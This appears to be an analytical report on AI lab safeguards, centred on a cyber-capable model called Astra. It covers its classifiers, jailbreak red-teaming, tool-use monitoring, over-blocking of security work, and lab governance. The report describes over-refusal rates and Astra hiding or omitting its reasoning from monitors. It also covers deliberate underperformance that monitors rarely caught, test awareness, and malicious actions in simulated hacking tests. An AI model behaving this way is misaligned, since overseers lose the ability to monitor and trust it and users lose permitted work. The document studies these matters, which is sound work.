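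The remaining 8.5% is also high enough to help a persistent attacker. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who tried eight different prompts would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI ran this test without its other safeguards, which have to stop most of what gets through.

The classifiers run in two stages. The first, based partly on activation probes, flags conversations about hacking or biology, and the second checks whether an answer breaks the rules. In higher-risk uses, the system can pause an answer during the second check and then resume it. If the first stage flags a harmless conversation and the second correctly clears it, the user has only a short wait.

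The stricter version of Astra for higher-risk accounts refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defense. OpenAI also analyzes account activity offline for patterns, such as repeated attempts to chain attacks together. Depending on what it finds, it may restrict the account, invite the user to apply for trusted access or ban them. The company acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is imprecise.

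OpenAI tested these layers with automated attacks, one part of which used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The automated attackers had an advantage because they could often see Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies. The attacks found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and OpenAI added defenses against those jailbreaks. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

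### Monitoring what Astra does

To guard against unauthorized action, OpenAI runs a monitor on nearly all of the tool use Astra does for customers. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions together for signs that Astra has gone beyond the user's instructions, for example by moving private data or deleting files. OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The 20% estimate for its internal monitor may not apply, because customers use the model differently from researchers.

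The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so Astra can do harm before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also varies with how customers connect to the model. Some requests reach OpenAI with nothing linking them to earlier ones. OpenAI still checks these individually and can send an alert, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically, which is an important gap when harm builds up over many steps.

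OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the company's biology safeguards as a precedent for this approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and consulted outside experts. Those safeguards dealt mainly with malicious people. OpenAI, like Anthropic, assumed that a novice would need repeated help, but in hacking one working exploit can be enough to start an attack.

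### When a check stops the work

OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend". If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and decide whether to continue. If the task is running through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model, it stops.

The same false alarm disrupts some customers much more than others. Someone sitting at a keyboard loses a few minutes, but a company that leaves an agent to update its software overnight may find that the agent stopped at midnight. OpenAI says that users can't resume API conversations that have been stopped. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data may also get less explanation of what went wrong, which makes a mistake harder to dispute.

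The misuse checks can affect people who did nothing suspicious. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of developer documentation, warns that the company may suspend a whole organization's access if the organization hasn't given each user a separate identifier. If one person probed for flaws through a hospital software company's chatbot, every hospital that uses the chatbot could lose access. The suspension can last seven days, although customers can appeal. If users have identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Identifiers are a simple way to reduce the harm from false positives, but the customer has to set them up.

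### Daybreak and the defenders

Trusted access is OpenAI's main remedy for blocked security work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity and using stronger account security. A separate tier, Daybreak Red, requires further approval.

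OpenAI measured how much work Astra completed with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a trial exploit to confirm that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defenses | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue therefore restores most of this work for people who have access to it. It also raised completion of finding, analyzing and patching flaws to 100%. But with ordinary access, the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were almost as low, at 5% and 8%. Ordinary users had lost this work before Astra's release, so the extra friction at launch must have come mostly from other tasks, such as long agent runs and borderline requests.

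Vetting is less useful in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, and it used an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini. A company under attack can't wait for a lab to approve its application. It may not have applied beforehand, because organizations that don't specialize in security have little reason to join a program for security professionals.

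### What has happened since the launch

The clearest measurement of over-blocking comes from SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks. In its tests, Astra with safeguards on blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%.

If one in a thousand biology requests is harmful, then at these refusal rates Astra would refuse 167 more harmful requests per million than its predecessor and about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 220 more harmless requests refused for each additional harmful one. The true ratio is probably lower, because test questions tend to be closer than ordinary ones to the boundary between harmless and harmful. On sensitive topics in general, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmless requests. The added blocking therefore seems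 to affect mostly specialists, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

OpenAI tells developers that it expects its hacking checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but it doesn't give a rate. Complaints are a poor substitute for a rate because many blocked users never file one, but they can reveal specific faults. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported more than 30 complaints on GitHub in April 2026 about the classifier on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Some users said it didn't recognize their approved exemptions when they used the API. The same fault in Daybreak would undo the main remedy for over-blocking. There seems to be no comparable public count of complaints about Astra.

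On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, Luna, with the less restrictive safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6, because neither model reached the Critical level. Customers whose work didn't need Astra's full abilities could switch to one of them.

Astra's successors haven't loosened the safeguards for ordinary users as promised. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 in September. GPT-6.2 followed on November 17, eleven weeks after Astra's release, with stricter safeguards against hacking that OpenAI said might constrain some security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also adjusted the boundary for refusing high-risk requests after it found that the new models resisted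 jailbreaks less well.

### Better behavior and less informative reasoning

Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, but it was also better at controlling or omitting the written reasoning that monitors read. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it not to think about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

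| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system planted in a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate failures on a knowledge test that a reasoning monitor caught, when told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

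The change in reasoning makes the improvement in behavior somewhat uncertain. OpenAI judged misbehavior in the coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. For this to explain the whole drop from 73 to 34, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehavior as Sol's, which seems unlikely but possible. The planted-system test doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI counted actual attacks.

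Astra may also behave well in tests because it recognizes them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 41% to 51% of Astra's samples mentioned being tested, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer, an AI news publication, argued that the combination of this awareness and Astra's less readable reasoning is worrying.

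The UK's AI Security Institute got worse results than OpenAI when it put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected what Astra did.

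OpenAI is fairly confident that directly grading what the model wrote didn't cause the change in reasoning. If so, a rule like Google's against penalizing reasoning would not have prevented it. Another possible cause is that Astra needs less written reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra could solve math problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

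### How many layers are left

How much protection monitoring adds to alignment training depends on the harm. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted system, mentioning a monitor that read only its reasoning made Astra write less reasoning, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack, so monitoring still adds protection against this kind of harm.

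Deliberate underperformance is different, because the actions look like honest mistakes. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on programming tasks and hide it, the first stage of the production monitor caught 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The company has little protection against this besides alignment training, which it judges partly through tests on which a model could deliberately perform badly.

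These failures mostly occurred when OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, and they don't show that Astra would do so on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, and Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

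A layer of safeguards can also disappear without anyone outside the lab noticing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of that model that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the biology classifiers were switched off. GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. Every version with the full safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio reported it, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

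This is a success for robust design, since the classifiers made up for the missing refusals. It also illustrates Sagan's worry about overconfidence, because a lab that tested only the whole stack could believe it had two working layers when it had one. To detect this, a lab has to do the extra work of testing each layer with the others off.

### Starting strict or starting narrow

If a lab starts with strict safeguards and loosens them later, the first people harmed are legitimate users, who mostly lose time when they are blocked. Starting with narrow safeguards and adding more later first harms the victims of attacks, who may not be able to undo the damage, as the people in Grok's sexualized images discovered.

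Strict checks that blocked $2 million of legitimate work a week would be worth having if they cut the weekly chance of an attack costing $2 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. A loss of that size is a reasonable assumption, because OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences.

But some of the blocked work would have prevented attacks. Suppose the checks cut the chance of an attack using Astra by 0.15 points, but also stop defenders from fixing flaws, which raises the chance of an equally harmful attack by 0.1 points. The net benefit is then only 0.05 points, which is no longer enough to justify the checks. This is the best argument against starting with strict safeguards in cybersecurity. It gets stronger as attackers gain access to other capable models, and is weaker when one model is far ahead, as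 Astra seemed to be in September.

Strict and narrow safeguards also give a lab different evidence. A lab that starts with strict safeguards can review blocked requests and find its false positives fairly quickly, but it can't know which of those requests would have led to an attack. A lab that starts with narrow ones learns about harm only after it happens. Attacks on critical infrastructure seem too harmful to learn about this way, so OpenAI was probably right to start strict. The same reasoning supports its decision to give GPT-6 Sol and Luna lighter safeguards.

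A lab that starts with strict safeguards may not loosen them later. Anthropic greatly narrowed Fable 5's biology blocking within about two months, while OpenAI's limits on hacking became stricter. According to Forlini, OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to loosen those limits. That reason is strongest for large organizations that can pay and pass vetting, and much weaker for students, small companies and volunteers who maintain free software. These users could stay blocked long after the largest customers have access.

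OpenAI says it will expand access once it is confident that Astra has "the right calibration". Customers can't check that from outside. If OpenAI published a limit on the share of harmless security requests that the safeguards may block, customers would have something to check.

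## Who argues for more protection and who for less

Customers can't see how OpenAI judges whether Astra's safeguards are too strict. Outsiders know little about the arguments behind such decisions at any lab, because labs publish their policies and test results but rarely their internal disagreements. What they publish also serves their image, so a company's description of its careful review process may be accurate, promotional or both.

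### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Testimony under oath deserves the most trust, because courts can punish witnesses for lying and opposing lawyers can question them. Most of it comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk owns a competitor, which gave his lawyers a reason to ask about OpenAI's failings. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict decided Musk's claims against the company, so it doesn't establish whether each witness was accurate.

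Written rules about who decides come next. They show who can approve or stop a release, but not who argued for it. Signed papers and essays are weaker evidence about what happened, though they show what a person was willing to defend in public, usually with the employer's approval. An admission that embarrasses the employer deserves more weight than praise. Interviews are harder to check, and anonymous reports are harder still, though they may give the most accurate account of the real argument.

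In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and included the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff now handle the work by subject. The accounts differ on whether that arrangement is still a team, and neither account shows whether the people in it have more or less influence than before.

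Outside grades don't show how much influence cautious staff have inside a lab. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put it first in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic's lead rests partly on its transparency, and a lab can be open about its rules without giving cautious staff much say.

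A pilot that OpenAI announced in November may provide better evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor who can talk to staff might learn that a team asked for a safeguard and didn't get it, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

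### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

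Under the OpenAI framework, leaders can decide without the group's participation, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. A member who regularly objected could therefore lose the seat within a year, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

The group's influence comes mainly from its written records. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the group would do so knowing that colleagues could read what it had advised.

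The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, is above the executives. The 2025 framework lets the board reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further promises. Under these, the committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release. The company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

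It is less clear how well this works in practice. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), run by two advocacy groups that had criticized the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The committee's members are part-time directors. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in September, so almost everyone overseeing the company also helped run it.

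OpenAI also departed from the text of its framework in at least one case. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until the company has specified a Critical standard for safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and had rated Astra Critical by September 1, but it had not updated the framework by then. It published detailed safeguards for Astra, but the people who designed them also had to decide, without a prior standard, whether they were enough.

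### What witnesses said about the reviews

The best evidence that OpenAI's board committee has used its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, the one director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's questions or requests for data ended up delaying a model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

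Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has some influence. But the public can't judge how strict it is without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept. The testimony also predates the Hugging Face incident, the committee's hardest test.

Other witnesses described people bypassing an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. Lenz, a fact-checking site, quotes a Reuters report in which Murati says she compared Altman's account with that of "Jason", apparently general counsel Jason Kwon. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former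 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's wider complaint that Altman told different people opposite things.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified about a GPT-4 release that went ahead before the board had reviewed it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell didn't think the model was very dangerous but was concerned that OpenAI needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful. Campbell was asking the company to follow its existing process, not to add safeguards. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also agreed that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

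The board's history suggests that a committee with the legal power to halt a release may hesitate to use it if it expects staff and investors to side with the chief executive. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Natasha McCauley, one of those directors, then resigned. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that she had joined in 2018 feeling "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure.

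### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives more formal power to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which governed the Claude Opus 4 decision, the officer approves training and release decisions that depend on the policy, reviews major contracts, handles reports of rule-breaking and tells the board about serious cases. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate, so either could presumably hold up the decision.

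Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A founder is harder to ignore than a mid-level safety manager. But he also answers for research progress, so he may have to weigh the arguments for more and less protection himself.

Google spreads the responsibility across committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed three bodies that might approve a plan for reducing risk: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which of them had to agree. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, meaning internal and external oversight, among the features the labs' policies share, but each lab sets it up differently.

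| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two, presumably; they inform the board |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Staff who test the model and draft a response plan | One or more internal councils | Not specified |

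All three arrangements leave the decision with people the company employs or appoints. OpenAI's has the clearest outside check on paper, because the committee, whose chair does not sit on the company's board, answers to the Foundation.

### When a rival releases an unprotected model

Since April 2025, OpenAI's leaders may also adjust the company's requirements in a field if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that field and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

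Fortune (2025) put this more starkly, saying OpenAI could release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The changes divided experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing an update at all.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use another model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.8 percentage points if no other model could help. Then a rival releases an unprotected model, and three quarters of the attackers OpenAI would have stopped use it to succeed. The safeguard now cuts the chance by only 0.2 points. If an attack would cause a $2 billion loss, the safeguard's yearly value falls from $16 million to $4 million, so a $10 million safeguard would now cost more than it saves.

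But the clause concerns severe harm, which OpenAI measures in hundreds of billions of dollars. For a $200 billion loss, the same safeguard is still worth $400 million a year. Its value would fall below $10 million only if more than 99% of the blocked attackers succeeded elsewhere. So if OpenAI applies its first condition honestly, it should rarely be able to use the clause when the harm is expensive and the safeguard is fairly cheap.

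The main objection is that OpenAI judges this for itself, just when it is losing customers to a less careful competitor. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival prevents a race to drop safeguards entirely, but it bases OpenAI's minimum on the weakest lab's safeguards instead of on the danger. A defender of the clause could reply that the world also becomes less safe when a careful lab loses its users to a careless one. That reply is stronger for safeguards that block a lot of ordinary work than for ones users never notice.

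OpenAI doesn't identify in the framework who asked for the clause. Sales staff had an obvious reason to want it, but so did any safety researcher who expected the company to drop an unconditional promise under pressure and preferred to set conditions in advance.

### What each role answers for

A reasonable guess is that safety staff want more protection and product staff want less, because the two roles answer for different costs and losses.

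| Role | Costs it answers for | Losses it answers for | Public evidence of its views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safeguards that block too much or don't work | Misuse and misbehavior that nobody caught | Testimony, signed papers, a resignation |
| Security | Slower access for colleagues | Break-ins and stolen models | One recorded decision, few named statements |
| Infrastructure | Computing, migrations, idle machines | Outages and failed isolation | Incentives only |
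| Product and sales | Blocked customers, late releases | Customers who leave after an incident | Incentives only |
| Policy and legal | Compliance work, promises the company can't keep | Fines and lawsuits | Company documents, few named statements |
| Executives | All of these | All of these | Signed statements and testimony |

The evidence is biased towards the obvious guess that safety researchers argue for more protection and product managers for less. A safety researcher who loses an argument may resign and explain why, and journalists will report it, whereas a product manager who loses one usually has nothing to gain by saying publicly that the company is too careful.

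### Safety researchers

The best-known example is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike knew the facts and put his name to the statement, but he was on the losing side of a dispute and was describing OpenAI as it was two years ago.

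Safety researchers have also done work that a cost-conscious product manager would ask for. Leike later joined Anthropic and co-authored its first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, much of which concerned how to block fewer harmless requests. Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, who also worked on that paper, then led the redesign that made the classifiers cheap to run. Safety researchers have good reason to do this work, since a company is much less likely to switch off a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

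Amelia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, and many colleagues did similar work in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering, and reported that the models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. At Google, the researchers who built the Gemini probes gave false alarms on ordinary traffic much more weight than missed attacks, and they did so out of concern for users, without pressure from people outside safety research.

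Safety staff also disagree about where to spend effort, as Karnofsky's doubts about Anthropic's focus on jailbreaks suggest. A researcher can want more protection against one danger and less against another, so "more" and "less" often describe these arguments poorly.

Departures are harder to interpret. In July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving. Without a stated reason, his departure isn't evidence that he asked for safeguards and was refused. Hires get less attention, such as OpenAI's hiring of Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February as its head of preparedness.

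### Security and infrastructure staff

In the one case with a public record, security staff did not stop suspicious work early, even though they are held responsible for break-ins. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the hacking tests on June 27, about three weeks before the company discovered the attack on Hugging Face. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's report.

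The responders probably cared about safety, but they were watching a test that was supposed to look like hacking, which makes a real problem easy to dismiss. One OpenAI employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and people who often see small incidents can come to regard them as normal. What people have recently got used to therefore predicts their recommendations better than their role does.

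Security staff have a formal say at OpenAI, where the chief information security officer can propose changes to the document the company uses to comply with safety laws. At Anthropic, the disagreement over what the Level 3 security standard meant seems to have been as much about what was achievable as about what was desirable.

The incentives of infrastructure staff, who run the computers, are public, but their views are not. They have to find machines for monitoring and move research to safer environments, and colleagues notice when a safeguard interrupts a job. They are also responsible for isolation, which failed at OpenAI in July and September. An engineer might reasonably oppose a monitor that uses a fifth more computing but support a network barrier that costs much less to run.

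Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. If monitoring added 20%, it would add about $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 or more for each of the heaviest users. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the cost of monitoring still grows with every agent that researchers start.

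Monitoring therefore takes up machines that researchers want for experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. A team rushing to finish experiments has a reason to want fewer checks, even if it works on safety.

### Product and sales staff

The evidence about product and sales staff is also limited to their incentives. They hear from customers whose work a safeguard has blocked, and they have to explain late releases. Most of the losses a safeguard prevents don't appear in their figures.

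Suppose a safeguard loses $1 million of business a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $2 million a year. A company that counts the whole loss from a disaster should keep the safeguard. But the sales team sees the lost business every year and sees no benefit in 999 years out of 1,000, so a salesperson could sincerely conclude that the safeguard is useless.

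Commercial interests don't always favor weaker protection. A bank wants a model that does its security work without interruption, but it also doesn't want attackers to have one. Two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain treats this as a possible conflict of interest, which it is, but it doesn't obviously push the two directors towards lean safeguards.

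A product decision can also protect a safeguard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that when the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's reasoning from users because showing it would have created pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable. A secondary reason, he says, was to make the model harder for competitors to copy. Users lost something useful, which the product team evidently accepted.

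### Policy and legal staff

Lawyers answer for promises the company breaks, so they have a reason to prefer promises it can easily keep. OpenAI's documents are consistent with this. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine a developer for failing to follow such a document, while OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is mostly voluntary.

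OpenAI's voluntary framework commits it to halting development at the Critical level until it has a standard for safeguards, but its legal framework has no such rule. The voluntary framework says OpenAI will work with outside testers when it judges that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. The legal one says it "may solicit and obtain input". Critics describe the legal framework, which is newer, as a watered-down version of the voluntary one.

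The law seems to have made OpenAI's promises more cautious in wording but broader in scope. The legal framework covers any incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the voluntary one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the voluntary one in 2025.

The legal framework also lists who can propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. Product, sales and infrastructure are not listed separately, so they would have to go through an executive. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the company needs, and the board committee oversees material changes. Safety leaders can therefore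 propose changes, but lawyers have a large say in which ones become binding.

No law set the timetable for reviewing OpenAI's voluntary framework, but the company had promised to review it at least once a year. By August 2026 the framework was 16 months old, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting all of it after the Hugging Face incident.

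Policy staff speak for the company in public, and OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, it supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on safeguards against biological threats. This public support doesn't show that policy staff win arguments for more protection inside the company. A law that binds every lab makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, so a company can sincerely want the law and still hesitate to act first.

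### Chief scientists and chief executives

Pachocki (2026), who leads OpenAI's research, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. In July he had also signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

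Pachocki argues that labs have to watch what a model does because they have no good theory of how it will carry its training over to new situations. OpenAI had relied mainly on reading the model's reasoning, which he says is becoming less dependable. He points to the changes that OpenAI measured in Astra, and says models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. He expects progress in AI to depend more and more on how confident labs are in their monitoring.

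Pachocki also says the strongest argument on the other side is that the world needs capable, aligned models to defend against dangerous ones. He thinks there is only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. A slowdown would use up some of that time. He accepts the argument as a reason to keep building, but not as an excuse for racing.

The essay deserves some weight because a slowdown would affect Pachocki's own department, and because he admits that one of OpenAI's main safeguards is getting weaker. But it appeared on the company's website, three days after the release of Astra. He also says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. On the day the essay was published, OpenAI reported that its research organization was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.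 Pachocki seems to want everyone to slow down together, and to keep OpenAI near the front until they do.

Constantin noted that Altman called the essay important. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later made a similar proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They want labs to agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. They did not specify where the thresholds should be or how a lab would pass.

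They wrote that OpenAI's pauses in 2026 hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. The same reasoning led Anthropic to loosen its commitments in February. Executives at both companies say they would accept more protection if their competitors did too. That proposal requires little of OpenAI until others agree to it, so the pauses are better evidence of which protections its executives will accept even when they set the company back.

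Executives who mainly sell to businesses have a different reason to favor some safeguards. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* reported that he thinks an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Business customers are likely to want that control for themselves, which gives Microsoft, a major seller of AI, a reason to argue for more protection. The safeguard also blocks no work until somebody uses it.
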